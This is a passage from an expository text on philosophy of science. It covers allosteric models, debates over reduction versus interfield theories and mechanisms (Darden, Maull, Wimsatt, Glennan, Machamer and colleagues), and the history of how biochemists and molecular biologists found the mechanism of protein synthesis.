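### How a protein can switch

An inducer binds to one site on the repressor protein and changes how another site binds DNA, rather than taking the repressor's place on the DNA. Biochemists call such an effect allosteric. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has a related property. When oxygen binds to one of its four binding sites, the others become more likely to bind oxygen. A graph of oxygen bound against oxygen available is therefore S-shaped, flat at first and then steep.

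*On the Nature of Allosteric Transitions* (Monod, Wyman and Changeux, 1965) explained such curves by the structure of the protein. In the model, the protein consists of identical subunits arranged symmetrically, each with one site for a given ligand (a molecule that binds to the protein). The protein has two states, R and T, and all its subunits change state together. It switches between these states even when no ligand is present. A ligand that binds more tightly to R shifts the balance towards R, because proteins that have bound it are less likely to return to T.

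The fraction of the protein in state R is

R̄ = (1 + a)ⁿ / [(1 + a)ⁿ + L(1 + ca)ⁿ]

where

- n is the number of subunits, and so of binding sites for the ligand;
- L is the ratio of T to R when no ligand is present;
- a is the concentration of free ligand divided by K_R, the dissociation constant of a site in state R. This is the concentration at which half of such sites are occupied;
- c is K_R/K_T, where K_T is the dissociation constant in state T. It is below 1 if the ligand prefers R.

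The equation follows from adding up the relative amounts of each possible form of the protein. In state R, the ratio of occupied to empty sites is a, so each site contributes a factor of 1 + a. The n sites bind ligand independently within a state, which gives (1 + a)ⁿ. In state T, each site contributes 1 + ca, and the total is multiplied by L because there is L times as much T as R when no ligand is bound. If c = 1, the ligand binds both states equally well, and R̄ stays at 1/(1 + L) at any ligand concentration.

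Suppose a protein has L = 1000 and a ligand that binds only to R, so c = 0. These constants are invented for easy arithmetic. The table compares four subunits with one:

| a | R̄ with n = 4 | R̄ with n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.011 |

Raising a from 1 to 10 switches a protein with four subunits from almost entirely off to almost entirely on. At a = 10, the fraction that is on is 11⁴/(11⁴ + 1000), or about 94%. A protein with one subunit hardly responds over the same range. Monod and colleagues made a similar comparison at a = 9, where a four-subunit protein has ten times as much R as T. A protein with one subunit would need more than a thousand times as much ligand to reach that ratio.

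Monod, Wyman and Changeux could fit their theory to measurements of horse haemoglobin, with L = 9054 and c = 0.014, but they did not think a close fit was a good test. Threonine deaminase, an *E. coli* enzyme that acts on the amino acid threonine and is inhibited by another amino acid, isoleucine, provided a better one. Its response to threonine is S-shaped even without isoleucine. According to the theory, the resting enzyme must then be mostly in the state that binds threonine poorly and isoleucine well. Adding isoleucine alone would therefore switch almost none of the enzyme to a different state, so the binding curve for isoleucine should not be S-shaped. Changeux had already tested this prediction and confirmed it.

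The structural evidence was less complete. X-ray studies showed that haemoglobin's subunits move relative to one another when oxygen binds and the molecule keeps its symmetry. They did not show the expected changes within the subunits, though the images were too coarse to rule out small ones. Monod and colleagues called their model "an over-simplified first approximation", and Daniel Koshland proposed a rival theory in which the ligand induces the protein's change of shape.

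Darden and Maull connect this theory to the operon. In their account, the long failure to isolate the repressor led Monod to ask how it interacts with the inducer, and he noticed that its activity curve resembled that of haemoglobin and certain enzymes. The 1965 paper gives little sign of this. Its table of 24 systems contains haemoglobin and 23 enzymes but no lac repressor. Support for the claim that one interfield theory led to the other therefore has to come from elsewhere in the history. The allosteric theory did turn out to fit the repressor. *In vitro transcription accurately predicts lac repressor phenotype in vivo* describes a model in which the repressor binds the operator tightly in one state and weakly in another, and the inducer shifts the balance towards the weak-binding state.

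### Are these reductions after all?

Darden and Maull concluded that all three of their cases involve the same kind of theory, although philosophers would have classified them differently. The operon and allosteric theories can seem reductive, unlike the chromosome theory. Darden and Maull suspected that this is because the operon and allosteric theories mainly relate causes to effects, which may look more reductive than the chromosome theory's relation of a part to a whole.

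This suggestion is strange because Oppenheim and Putnam had defined micro-reduction by the relation of parts to wholes, but Darden and Maull offered it only as a starting speculation. The direction of explanation seems a better guide. In the lac operon, the behaviour of small molecules explains when a bacterium makes an enzyme, whereas in the chromosome theory, the separation of paired chromosomes explains why the smaller genes they carry separate. People who expect small things to explain large ones will see a reduction only in the operon.

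Darden and Maull also concluded that an interfield theory eliminates no field, theory or domain. Genetics and biochemistry kept their own problems and techniques after 1961, even as researchers coordinated them more closely. This is true, but it is a weak objection to Nagel. The gas laws are still laws after physicists deduce them from mechanics, and physicists still measure temperature. Darden and Maull put "eliminated" in quotation marks and explained that it meant, at the least, being a deductive consequence of a more general theory.

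A reductionist can also argue that the biochemical account of gene control is just what reductionists said to expect, since biochemists found out what the repressor is and how the inducer affects it. The account even allows quantitative predictions. In *Non-specific DNA Binding of Genome Regulating Proteins as a Biological Control Mechanism*, von Hippel, Revzin and colleagues (1974) used chemical equilibrium equations for the lac system, with measured binding constants and total concentrations, to compute how much of each molecular combination a cell should contain. *Statistical mechanics of Monod-Wyman-Changeux (MWC) models* (2013) likewise derives the activity of allosteric molecules from general physical principles. The constants in such calculations usually come from experiments on the particular molecules, but Nagel's model of reduction allows premises about the conditions of the case.

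The reply succeeds for particular results, since one can deduce each row of the table of double-copy bacteria from the molecular account, including which allele is dominant. But the deductions also bring back Hull's difficulty about the word "dominant", because the two cases of dominance work differently. The i⁺ allele is dominant over i⁻ because its product travels to both operators. The oᶜ allele is dominant over o⁺ because it is a site that no product can shut down, and its dominance extends only to the genes beside it. A single bridge statement for "dominant" would have to cover both of these mechanisms in addition to those already listed. The operon therefore gives reductionists good molecular explanations of genetic facts, but not the general connection between two theories that Schaffner's model required.

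The reply also leaves out how researchers reached the biochemical account. Gilbert and Müller-Hill knew from genetic crosses that there was a repressor to look for, that it should bind inducers, and which mutants should lack it. Schaffner had remarked in 1974 that Jacob and Monod used biological and chemical ideas together, and Darden and Maull thought their own analysis explained why. A reductionist can accept all this as history and still insist that only the finished explanation matters. The disagreement is partly about what a philosophy of science should explain. If it should explain how scientists found the repressor, a deduction from completed biochemistry doesn't help, because the biochemistry was completed only after the discovery.

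Darden and Maull proposed, as a working hypothesis, that science is unified by a complex network of relations between fields rather than by Oppenheim and Putnam's hierarchy of reductions. They also saw much of the progress of modern biology as a series of theories connecting fields, from the chromosome theory through the double helix to the operon and allosteric proteins. The series shows that fields can become more closely connected while each continues its own work. It is weaker evidence for a network over a hierarchy, because it leads from chromosomes to DNA, to the proteins that control DNA and then to the shapes of those proteins, and most of those steps would also fit a hierarchy.

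They claimed only to have found one way in which unity and progress occur, and they left open whether any single analysis fits all theories or all sciences. Their three examples are all successes from closely related parts of biology, so the examples cannot show how common such theories are or how often attempts to build them fail. The operon's history is another reason for caution. Biologists at first hoped that release from a repressor would be the general way in which genes switch on as an embryo develops, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* notes that later work found many other forms of gene regulation.

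## 1993 to 2000: explanation as the description of mechanisms

The explanation of how a bacterium switches on its lactose genes contains no law. It describes parts, such as the repressor and the operator, and what each part does to the next. Darden and Maull called such an account an interfield theory because of how it relates two fields. From the 1970s on, other philosophers looked more closely at how these accounts are built and concluded that they describe mechanisms. In 2000 Darden and two colleagues argued that biologists explain a great deal in this way, and that the deductive model of reduction fits their explanations badly.

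### Wimsatt's two kinds of reduction

William Wimsatt taught at the University of Chicago, where Darden and Maull wrote their dissertations. In *Reductive Explanation*, Wimsatt (1976) observed that most biologists see their work as discovering the mechanisms behind types of phenomena, rather than deriving theories from other theories. He added that they regard this work as reduction, or as closely tied to it, so he did not want to give up the word. He thought philosophers had confused two activities that are both called reduction.

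Wimsatt (2006), in *Reductionism and its heuristics*, restated the distinction, which builds on a 1973 paper by Thomas Nickles. In successional reduction, scientists compare a new theory with the one it replaces. For example, the equations of special relativity approach those of classical mechanics as an object's speed becomes small compared with the speed of light. The classical formula underestimates momentum by about 0.5% at a tenth of the speed of light and by about 13% at half. Physicists can use the comparison to judge when the older theory is still safe to use.

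In inter-level explanation, scientists explain what a whole does by the arrangement and workings of its parts. They don't need to start with a theory of either the whole or the parts. Wimsatt classified most of Darden and Maull's interfield theories as inter-level explanations and described them as mechanisms that span several levels.

The two activities also differ in what happens when they fail. If physicists cannot match an old theory to its successor even approximately, they may discard the things the old theory postulated. Biologists who cannot explain a trait by an organism's molecules need the higher-level description even more, because they have no other way to organize the phenomena. Wimsatt concluded that inter-level explanation never eliminates the thing to be explained, whether it succeeds or fails.

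Wimsatt also gave a reason why scientists so early identify things at one level with things at another. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued in 1966 that the only evidence for an identity between mind and brain is a set of observed correspondences, and that anyone who goes on to call the two the same thing is merely expressing a taste for simplicity. Wimsatt answered with ten correspondences between genes and chromosomes that Darden had listed in her dissertation. Biologists knew only three of them when Sutton and Boveri proposed the chromosome theory: individuality, pairing and separation. Most of the others were predictions that followed from placing genes on chromosomes, some from genes to chromosomes and some from chromosomes to genes. A biologist who believed only in the three observed correspondences would have had no reason to expect a fourth. Wimsatt later counted another 43 predictions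 from the years up to the early 1920s.

Wimsatt doubted that anyone could translate a mechanism into laws. The generalization "Lactose makes *E. coli* produce β-galactosidase" fails if glucose is plentiful, if the permease gene is defective or if the repressor cannot bind allolactose. Someone who knows the mechanism can understand each exception as a way of interfering with it. But an exceptionless law would have to list all such exceptions in advance, and nobody could do that.

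### Finding the parts

In 1962 Herbert Simon, who worked on organizations and artificial intelligence, remarked that a person might be a reductionist in principle and a holist in practice. Wimsatt's 1972 conference paper *Complexity and Organization* started from this remark. If scientists cannot in practice calculate a complex system's behavior from its smallest parts, they need other ways to find out how it works.

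Bechtel and Richardson (1993), in *Discovering Complexity*, studied two of these ways. Decomposition is the attempt to distinguish a system's components, and localization assigns particular tasks to them. In the lac operon, for example, biologists assigned the task of splitting lactose to β-galactosidase and the task of controlling the enzyme's production to the repressor. Bechtel and Richardson treated both procedures as heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls their book the earliest clear statement of the new mechanist philosophy and notes that they deliberately set theory reduction aside.

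Decomposition is easiest in systems that Simon called nearly decomposable, where interactions within components are stronger than interactions between them. Researchers can then study each component largely on its own before asking how the components work together. Whether living things are nearly decomposable is an empirical question. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis at the London School of Economics, defends studying the parts of biochemical pathways in isolation but argues that near decomposability is the wrong concept to apply to these pathways.

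The chapters of *Discovering Complexity* move from direct localization to complex localization and then to integrated mechanisms. Research on fermentation followed a similar course. In 1897 Eduard Buchner found that juice from crushed yeast turns sugar into alcohol without any living cells. He credited the whole process to a single enzyme, which he called zymase. Later biochemists found that a series of enzymes is involved, each speeding up one reaction. They then found that the reactions depend on each other in both directions, since later ones regenerate substances that earlier ones use up.

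Researchers may also have to redescribe what they are trying to explain, which Bechtel and Richardson call reconstituting the phenomena. For example, once biologists gave up the idea that lactose moulds an existing protein into the enzyme, they had to explain how a cell starts and stops making it.

### Glennan's mechanisms and laws

Stuart Glennan, another philosopher trained at Chicago, used mechanisms to address David Hume's problem about causation. Hume had argued that when one event causes another, we observe only that the second follows the first, not the necessity that is supposed to connect them. In *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, Glennan (1996) replied that the connection is usually a mechanism. He defined the mechanism behind a behaviour as a complex system that produces it through the interaction of its parts "according to direct causal laws".

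On this view, lactose causes a bacterium to make β-galactosidase because a mechanism, the operon, connects the two events. Within the operon, allolactose causes the repressor to release the DNA because of a smaller mechanism, by which the repressor changes shape. The explanation continues downwards until it reaches the fundamental laws of physics, which have no mechanisms behind them. Glennan thought his account did not need a theory of causation at that level. Critics have called the account circular because it explains causation by mechanisms, which it defines by causal laws.

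Glennan also required that it be possible in principle to remove a part from its mechanism and study it elsewhere. The lac repressor meets this requirement, since Gilbert and Müller-Hill purified it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the requirement may be too strong for some biochemical mechanisms, whose parts can be short-lived.

### Why entities and activities

By the late 1990s the word "mechanism" was common in science. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, found it in 597 titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997. They thought philosophers still had no adequate analysis of it. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from set-up conditions to termination conditions.

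Entities are things such as DNA molecules and nerve cells. Activities, such as unwinding, binding and pumping, are what entities do to produce change. Organization covers where the entities are, how they are shaped and oriented, and the order, rate and duration of their activities. For example, a signalling chemical can pass from one nerve cell to another only if the cells are close enough for it to diffuse across the gap.

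Some philosophers leave out activities and describe the world with only entities and their properties, including the capacity to act in certain ways. Machamer and colleagues object that one has to identify an activity before one can identify a capacity, since nobody knows that aspirin can relieve headaches without knowing that it does relieve them. Other philosophers leave out entities and hold that everything consists of processes. Machamer and colleagues object that in molecular biology and neurobiology, as far as anyone knows, every activity is the activity of some entity.

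The aspirin argument concerns how people find out about capacities. A philosopher who believes in capacities could accept it and still hold that a tablet has the capacity while it sits in its packet. The argument therefore better supports including activities in descriptions of mechanisms than counting them among the basic constituents of the world. Machamer and colleagues make a stronger case with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's observation that "cause" is a very general word and that more specific verbs such as "push", "burn" and "carry" give it content. A biologist who knows only that one molecule "interacts with" another still has most of the mechanism to discover.

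A complete description of a mechanism has what they call productive continuity, meaning it has no gaps between the beginning and the end. In a diagram such as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. If nobody can say what that activity is, part of the explanation is missing.

They also require that a mechanism work in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part. They do not think this regularity requires a law of nature, which is their main disagreement with Glennan. Ohm's law describes some aspects of signalling between nerve cells, but they write that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Biologists can still say what would happen in cases that never arise, for example that changing a certain DNA base would produce a protein that binds more tightly, provided the cell made the protein as usual.

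Their claim about binding needs some qualification because von Hippel and colleagues had already applied general equilibrium equations to the lac repressor. Glennan could count these equations as laws, and Machamer and colleagues could reply that they do not describe what holds this protein to this stretch of DNA.

### How a sodium channel opens

Their main example comes from nerve cells. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. Sodium ions, which are positively charged, are more concentrated outside. The cell membrane contains sodium channels, proteins that can open to let these ions in. Depolarization is a change in the membrane voltage in the positive direction.

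At the start, the channel is closed. Part of it is a corkscrew-shaped stretch called an alpha helix, which has positively charged amino acids at regular intervals and acts as the gate. Another part is a hairpin turn with its own pattern of charges, which will line the pore. The temperature and acidity also have to be right. A depolarization is spreading along the membrane towards the channel. Then:

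1. The depolarization repels the positive charges in the helix.
2. The helix rotates about its axis, which opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends as a result, and the hairpins move into the pore, where their charges make it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions move through the pore into the cell, by diffusion and because the negative interior attracts them.

At the end, the cell contains more sodium, and the voltage inside has risen to a peak of roughly +50 mV. Machamer and colleagues stress that the process is continuous and that dividing it into stages is a convenience. They also avoid the words "input" and "output". The first step needs the shape of the helix and the position of its charges, but these are parts of the channel rather than things fed into it, and nothing comes out when the process ends.

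### The same account as a list of regularities

A philosopher who follows Hume might prefer to describe the channel by what regularly follows what:

| Regularity | What the description of the mechanism adds |
|---|---|
| When the membrane depolarizes, the helix turns | The change in voltage repels the helix's positive charges |
| When the helix turns, the channel opens | The turn bends the protein and makes a pore |
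| When the channel opens, sodium enters much more easily than other ions | The charges lining the pore favour sodium |
| When sodium enters, the inside becomes less negative | Each ion carries a positive charge across the membrane |

The left-hand column is accurate and would be enough to predict that depolarization lets sodium in, but it doesn't show which features of the helix matter. Someone who knows that the voltage acts by repelling positive charges can predict that a helix with fewer of them will respond less sharply to voltage. Walter Stühmer and colleagues tested this in 1989 by replacing some of the charged amino acids, and the altered channels did respond less sharply. The left-hand column also doesn't show the direction of causation. If the helix turns exactly when the channel opens, that regularity is consistent with either event causing the other.

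A follower of Hume can reply by adding more regularities, such as "like charges move apart" and "proteins whose helices have fewer charges respond less sharply". With enough of these, the list supports the same experiments as the mechanism. Machamer and colleagues would still object that activities explain the regularities and keep them going, but the remaining dispute is about whether repelling is anything more than like charges regularly moving apart. They think it likely that people understand such activities by extending what they have seen and felt of pushing, pulling and turning, but say they cannot argue for this in the paper.

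The mechanism also does not replace laws altogether. Steps 1 to 4 do not explain why the voltage peaks near +50 mV rather than +500 mV. Explaining that requires an equation for the voltage at which the electrical force on sodium balances its tendency to diffuse inwards. At body temperature, this voltage is 26.7 mV × ln(concentration outside ÷ concentration inside), or about 61 mV if sodium is ten times as concentrated outside. Sodium alone cannot raise the voltage above that limit, and the leakage of other ions keeps the peak somewhat below it. This is compatible with the 2000 account, which allows that laws describe some activities, but a physiologist needs both the mechanism and the laws for a quantitative explanation.

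### Other definitions

Philosophers kept proposing definitions for another decade. In 2002 Glennan replaced his causal laws with generalizations that may have exceptions but continue to hold when someone changes the conditions they mention. That same year, James Woodward required that it be possible to change one component's behavior without changing how the others behave. In 2005 William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organization. *Mechanisms*, a survey chapter, contrasts all accounts based on interacting parts with the older approach of Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, who treated mechanisms as networks of continuous physical processes.

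In 2012, Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson tried to find a definition of mechanism that would suit every science and that the rival camps could accept. They proposed that a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of entities and activities organized so that they are responsible for the phenomenon.

| | What makes up a mechanism | How the parts bring about the result | Regular working required? |
|---|---|---|---|
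| **Glennan (1996)** | A complex system of parts | They interact according to direct causal laws | Yes, through the laws |
| **Machamer and colleagues (2000)** | Entities and activities | The activities produce each stage from the one before | Yes, at least for the most part |
| **Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005)** | Parts and operations | Their organized operations perform a function | Not stated |
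| **Illari and Williamson (2012)** | Entities and activities | Their organization makes them responsible for the phenomenon | No |

Glennan later adopted a very similar "minimal" definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it omits regularity to allow for mechanisms that work only once or erratically, and functions to allow for those that serve no purpose. Philosophers can agree on the wider definitions partly because these are less specific. "Responsible for" can mean that the mechanism produces the phenomenon as a final result, as a series of reactions produces alcohol, or that it underlies the phenomenon, as the movements of a channel's parts underlie the channel's opening. Someone who accepts the common definition can also side with either Glennan or Machamer and colleagues on whether activities need laws.

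### Levels and where they end

Mechanisms contain other mechanisms. The opening of the sodium channel is part of the mechanism of depolarization, which is part of the mechanism by which one nerve cell signals to another. That mechanism is in turn part of most larger mechanisms in the brain. Machamer and colleagues place something at a lower level only if it is a component of the mechanism that produces the higher-level phenomenon, however small it is. This removes the difficulty of placing chromosomes among Oppenheim and Putnam's six levels. In the mechanism of meiosis, chromosomes are components of the dividing cell, and nobody has to decide which level they occupy in science as a whole.

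At some point biologists stop taking things apart. Machamer and colleagues call this bottoming out, and they mean that researchers in a field have reached parts and activities they regard as unproblematic. Molecular biologists and molecular neurobiologists usually stop at large molecules, smaller molecules and ions. Machamer and colleagues sort the activities at this level into four kinds:

- *Geometrico-mechanical:* fitting, turning, bending and pushing.
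- *Electro-chemical:* attracting, repelling, and forming or breaking bonds.
- *Energetic:* activities that depend on thermodynamics, such as diffusion.
- *Electro-magnetic:* for example, the conduction of impulses along nerves.

The sodium channel alone involves three of these kinds of activity: its helix is repelled, the helix turns, and ions diffuse. Machamer and colleagues believe they have found the most important kinds, but they don't argue that their list is complete. They expect it to change, because scientists have added activities before. Seventeenth-century mechanists accepted only shapes, motions and collisions, and chemists and physicists later added chemical attraction, energy and electromagnetism.

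The level at which explanations bottom out depends on the field. Biologists at the end of the 1990s seldom used quantum physics to explain a chemical bond, though they could have done so if a problem required it. Glennan's regress, by contrast, ends at fundamental physics in every field. Machamer and colleagues leave open what the world ultimately consists of, which they can do because they describe where explanations stop in practice.

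### Schemas, sketches and possible mechanisms

Scientists seldom want every detail of a single case. A mechanism schema is an abstract description of a type of mechanism, which scientists can fill in with known parts and activities. DNA → RNA → protein is a schema. If a biologist fills it in with a stretch of DNA whose RNA copy has the sequence AUG UUU, they can use the schema and the genetic code to predict a protein fragment of methionine followed by phenylalanine.

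A schema can be abstract without being general. The schema DNA → RNA → protein holds for nearly all organisms. Some viruses make protein directly from RNA, and retroviruses first copy their RNA into DNA, which gives RNA → DNA → RNA → protein. These schemas contain no more detail than the first, but they apply to far fewer cases. Machamer and colleagues note that biologists sometimes use the word "theory" for sets of schemas like these, most of which do not hold universally.

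A mechanism sketch has gaps that nobody can yet fill. The model of the lac operon was a sketch in 1960, when nobody knew what the repressor was or whether it acted on DNA. The sketch was useful because it showed biochemists what was missing.

Biologists test a schema by changing one part of a mechanism and observing what happens at the end. If a prediction fails and the experiment was sound, they may have been wrong about the set-up conditions, or they may need to replace one entity, activity or stage. They only sometimes have to give up the whole schema.

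A complete description of a mechanism can also be wrong. Machamer and colleagues distinguish accounts of how something possibly works from accounts of how it plausibly or actually works, and they hold that all of these can make a phenomenon intelligible. One of their examples is the old idea that nerves conduct signals by vibrating, which shows how a signal could travel but is false. An explanation's making sense of a phenomenon is therefore no evidence that it is true, and biologists need experiments to tell which possible mechanism is the actual one. Part of the paper's own account of the sodium channel now seems to be wrong. Structures of bacterial sodium channels, which crystallographers have obtained since 2011, have the pore lining in place even when the channel is closed, so the hairpins do not seem to move in at step 3.

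### The case against deductive reduction

The paper closes by arguing that the deductive models of Nagel and Schaffner do not fit neuroscience or molecular biology, either as accounts of explanation or as accounts of how theories change. Machamer and colleagues warn in their introduction that the later sections only hint at solutions, without developing the arguments in detail. Some of their reasons for rejecting the deductive models are much stronger than others.

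Machamer and colleagues say that identifying terms and deriving laws are peripheral to their examples, and that Schaffner admits as much. Neither example contains a derivation, but Schaffner's concession was only about how molecular biology developed. It counts against his account of explanation only if a philosophical model of explanation should match what biologists actually do, which Machamer and colleagues assume throughout without defending. Their dismissal of identification also seems to conflict with Wimsatt's evidence that locating genes on chromosomes produced dozens of predictions, unless "identification" here means only the matching of terms between two theories that Schaffner's model requires.

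Their next reason is that explanations in these sciences span several levels. On the deductive model, lower levels explain higher ones. Machamer and colleagues answer that higher levels also help make sense of lower ones, because one cannot properly understand a sodium channel in isolation from its role in nerve impulses and signalling. They support this with only a few sentences of argument and one example. A reductionist could reply that someone who has never heard of a brain can understand steps 1 to 4. A biologist who knows the larger mechanism learns from it what the channel is for and why these steps deserve study, but not how the channel opens. Machamer and colleagues' argument is stronger if explaining the channel includes explaining its function, which they define as its role in a larger mechanism.

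The best-supported reason is that Nagel's model relates two theories as they stand at one time, whereas biologists build and revise their schemas piece by piece, often at several levels at once. Machamer and colleagues support this with a detailed history of protein synthesis, in which biochemists and molecular biologists began with different incomplete accounts and each field supplied parts that the other lacked.

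## How two fields found the mechanism of protein synthesis

To explain how cells make proteins, biologists had to find out where the energy for joining amino acids comes from and what determines their order. Cells build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, so even a chain of ten could have 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences. In the early 1950s, biochemists were studying the energy and molecular biologists were thinking about the order. In *Strategies in the Interfield Discovery of the Mechanism of Protein Synthesis* (2002), Darden and Craver made this history the mechanists' main example of a discovery by two fields. They date the integration of the two approaches to about 1965.

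### Two incomplete diagrams

Machamer and colleagues compare a diagram the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953 with one James Watson drew in February 1954. In Zamecnik's diagram, the cell produces ATP, a molecule that supplies energy for many reactions. The ATP activates amino acids, and particles called microsomes build them into protein. Microsomes later turned out to be ribosomes, the cell's sites of protein synthesis, with other cell material attached. In Watson's diagram, DNA gives rise to RNA, which puts the amino acids in order.

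| | Zamecnik, 1953 | Watson, 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| **Field** | Biochemistry | Molecular biology |
| **Main techniques** | Radioactive amino acids and extracts of rat liver | X-ray images and scale models of large molecules |
| **What they revealed** | Which parts of the cell and which energy sources the process needs | The shapes of the molecules and the weak bonds that hold them in shape |
| **What the diagram lacks** | Anything that orders the amino acids | A source of energy for joining them |

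Each field's gaps reflect its techniques. In Zamecnik's laboratory, Philip Siekevitz ground up rat liver, separated it into fractions in a centrifuge and added radioactive alanine, an amino acid. No fraction could make protein alone, but the microsomes could when he recombined them with the fluid left after centrifuging. Radioactivity in the protein showed how much alanine the extract had used, but not where in the chain it had gone. A model of DNA, on the other hand, doesn't show what a cell uses energy for.

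The diagrams make the two fields look more isolated than they were. In 1999, Zamecnik wrote to Machamer and colleagues that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role, and that he and Watson had discussed their work from 1954 on.

### Holes in the nucleic acid

George Gamow, a physicist with no experience in biology, proposed in 1953 that proteins form directly on DNA. *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA* (Fry, 2022) describes his model, in which the double helix has diamond-shaped holes with a base at each corner, and each kind of amino acid fits holes of one shape. Two opposite corners hold a base pair, either A–T or G–C. The other two corners can hold any two bases, which gives ten combinations if order does not matter. This makes 2 × 10 = 20 shapes, the same as the number of amino acids.

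Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The order of the RNA's bases would determine the shapes of successive holes and so the order of the amino acids, which would then bond to their neighbours.

Francis Crick criticized Gamow's model in early 1955 in a note to the RNA Tie Club, a group Gamow had founded to work on the genetic code. Neighbouring holes in the model share bases, so four bases in a row would determine two neighbouring amino acids, and at most 4⁴ = 256 of the 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs could occur. Crick compared the model with the few protein sequences Frederick Sanger had worked out and concluded that the code probably does not overlap.

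Crick's main objection was chemical. Valine, leucine and isoleucine are similar oily amino acids, and he could not see what feature of a nucleic acid would distinguish between them. DNA does have a pattern of sites for hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold its base pairs together.

In 1958 Andrei Belozersky and Alexander Spirin found that the DNA of different bacterial species varied greatly in composition, while their RNA was similar. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes. If this RNA hardly differs between species, it is unlikely to contain the instructions for very different proteins.

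Machamer and colleagues write that this finding disproved the model with holes in RNA. They describe the finding as a comparison of base sequences, but Belozersky and Spirin had measured only the proportions of the bases, and two RNAs with the same proportions can have different sequences. The finding was good evidence that ribosomal RNA is not the template for proteins, but it did not rule out amino acids fitting into holes in some other RNA. Crick's chemical argument was therefore a stronger objection to the idea of holes.

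### Transfer RNA

Crick suggested that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, and that the adaptor, not the amino acid, fits onto the template by forming hydrogen bonds with it. The simplest version required twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes. Watson replied that he disliked adaptors. Sydney Brenner, who had named the hypothesis, recalled 58 years later that biochemists at a London meeting in 1956 called it ridiculous, because they would already have found the twenty enzymes if they existed.

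Mahlon Hoagland, who worked with Zamecnik, had in fact reported enzymes of this kind in 1955. He and his colleagues went on to identify three steps:

1. An enzyme joins an amino acid to AMP, a part of the ATP molecule. The bond between them stores energy from the ATP.
2. The same enzyme moves the amino acid from the AMP to a small RNA, now called transfer RNA.
3. In the presence of microsomes and GTP, another energy-carrying molecule, the amino acid moves from the transfer RNA to a growing protein chain.

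To test the last step, Hoagland attached radioactive amino acids to the RNA, removed any free amino acids and ATP, and added the RNA to microsomes. Most of the radioactivity moved to protein, even with a large excess of ordinary amino acids present. If the radioactive ones had come off the RNA first, the excess would have diluted them and little radioactivity would have reached the protein.

Crick and Hoagland did not know of each other's work until late 1956, when Watson visited Hoagland and told him about the adaptor hypothesis. Hoagland was quickly convinced that it explained his results. Crick was slower to agree, because he expected an adaptor of about three bases, and Zamecnik had measured transfer RNA at about sixty bases. Crick proposed that the enzymes cut the RNA into smaller pieces. Zamecnik's laboratory looked for such pieces, and in 1960 Hoagland and Lucy Comly reported finding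 none.

### Messenger RNA

Transfer RNA still needed a template. Most researchers assumed that each gene makes its own ribosomes, which make only that gene's protein. The bacterial matings in Paris made this doubtful, because the recipients made β-galactosidase at a steady rate almost from the start. If the gene first had to produce a stock of its own ribosomes, the rate should have risen gradually.

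In 1961 Brenner, François Jacob and Matthew Meselson tested an alternative, in which a short-lived RNA carries a copy of the gene's sequence to ribosomes that can make any protein. They grew *E. coli* with heavy isotopes of carbon and nitrogen, which made the ribosomes unusually dense. Then they infected the bacteria with a virus and moved them to a medium with ordinary isotopes, so any new ribosomes would be light. Radioactive tracers marked the RNA and protein that the cells made after infection. Finally, the researchers spun the ribosomes in a salt solution, where particles settle at the level matching their density.

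Brenner and his colleagues found the new RNA attached to heavy ribosomes, which the cells had made before the virus arrived. If the virus's genes had made their own ribosomes, the RNA should have been in light ones. The team found no new ribosomes, and the old ones were also making the new protein. In the same issue of *Nature*, François Gros, Watson and colleagues reported a similar short-lived RNA in uninfected bacteria, which they had exposed to a radioactive RNA ingredient for only seconds.

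Messenger RNA also explains a detail in Belozersky and Spirin's results. The composition of the bacteria's RNA did vary slightly in step with that of their DNA, as one would expect if a small part of the RNA consisted of copies of genes.

### The poly-U experiment

Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei, biochemists at the US National Institutes of Health, discovered the first word of the genetic code in 1961. They prepared an extract of *E. coli* that contained ribosomes, transfer RNA and enzymes. An enzyme that destroys DNA kept the extract from making new messenger RNA, and the existing messenger RNA soon broke down. They then added an energy source, the amino acids and an artificial RNA called poly-U, whose only base is uracil (U), the RNA counterpart of thymine. In each test, one of the amino acids was radioactive. *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* explains that the artificial RNAs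 used in much of this work were made with an enzyme that links nucleotides without copying a template.

With radioactive phenylalanine, the results were:

| RNA added | Radioactivity in protein (counts per minute per milligram) |
|---|---|
| None | 44 |
| Poly-U | 39,800 |
| Poly-A | 50 |
| Poly-C | 38 |

Poly-U increased the incorporation of phenylalanine about 900-fold and had little or no effect on other amino acids. *Understanding biochemistry* reports that poly-C produced chains of proline and poly-A chains of lysine. The poly-U experiment did not show how many uracils specify one phenylalanine. Later that year, Crick, Brenner and colleagues used mutations in a virus to provide evidence that the number is three.

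The result also supported the messenger hypothesis, because ordinary bacterial ribosomes had translated RNA that no bacterium had made. Biochemists had used the kind of cell-free extract that Zamecnik's laboratory developed to answer a question about coding that molecular biologists had spent years on.

In 1962 François Chapeville and colleagues used an artificial RNA to test whether the transfer RNA or the amino acid determines the match with the template. They attached the amino acid cysteine to its transfer RNA and chemically converted it to alanine while it was still attached. They then added this transfer RNA, carrying alanine, to an extract with an RNA that specifies cysteine but not alanine. Alanine went into the protein where cysteine should have gone. The match therefore depends on the transfer RNA and not on the amino acid's shape, contrary to what Gamow and Watson had supposed.

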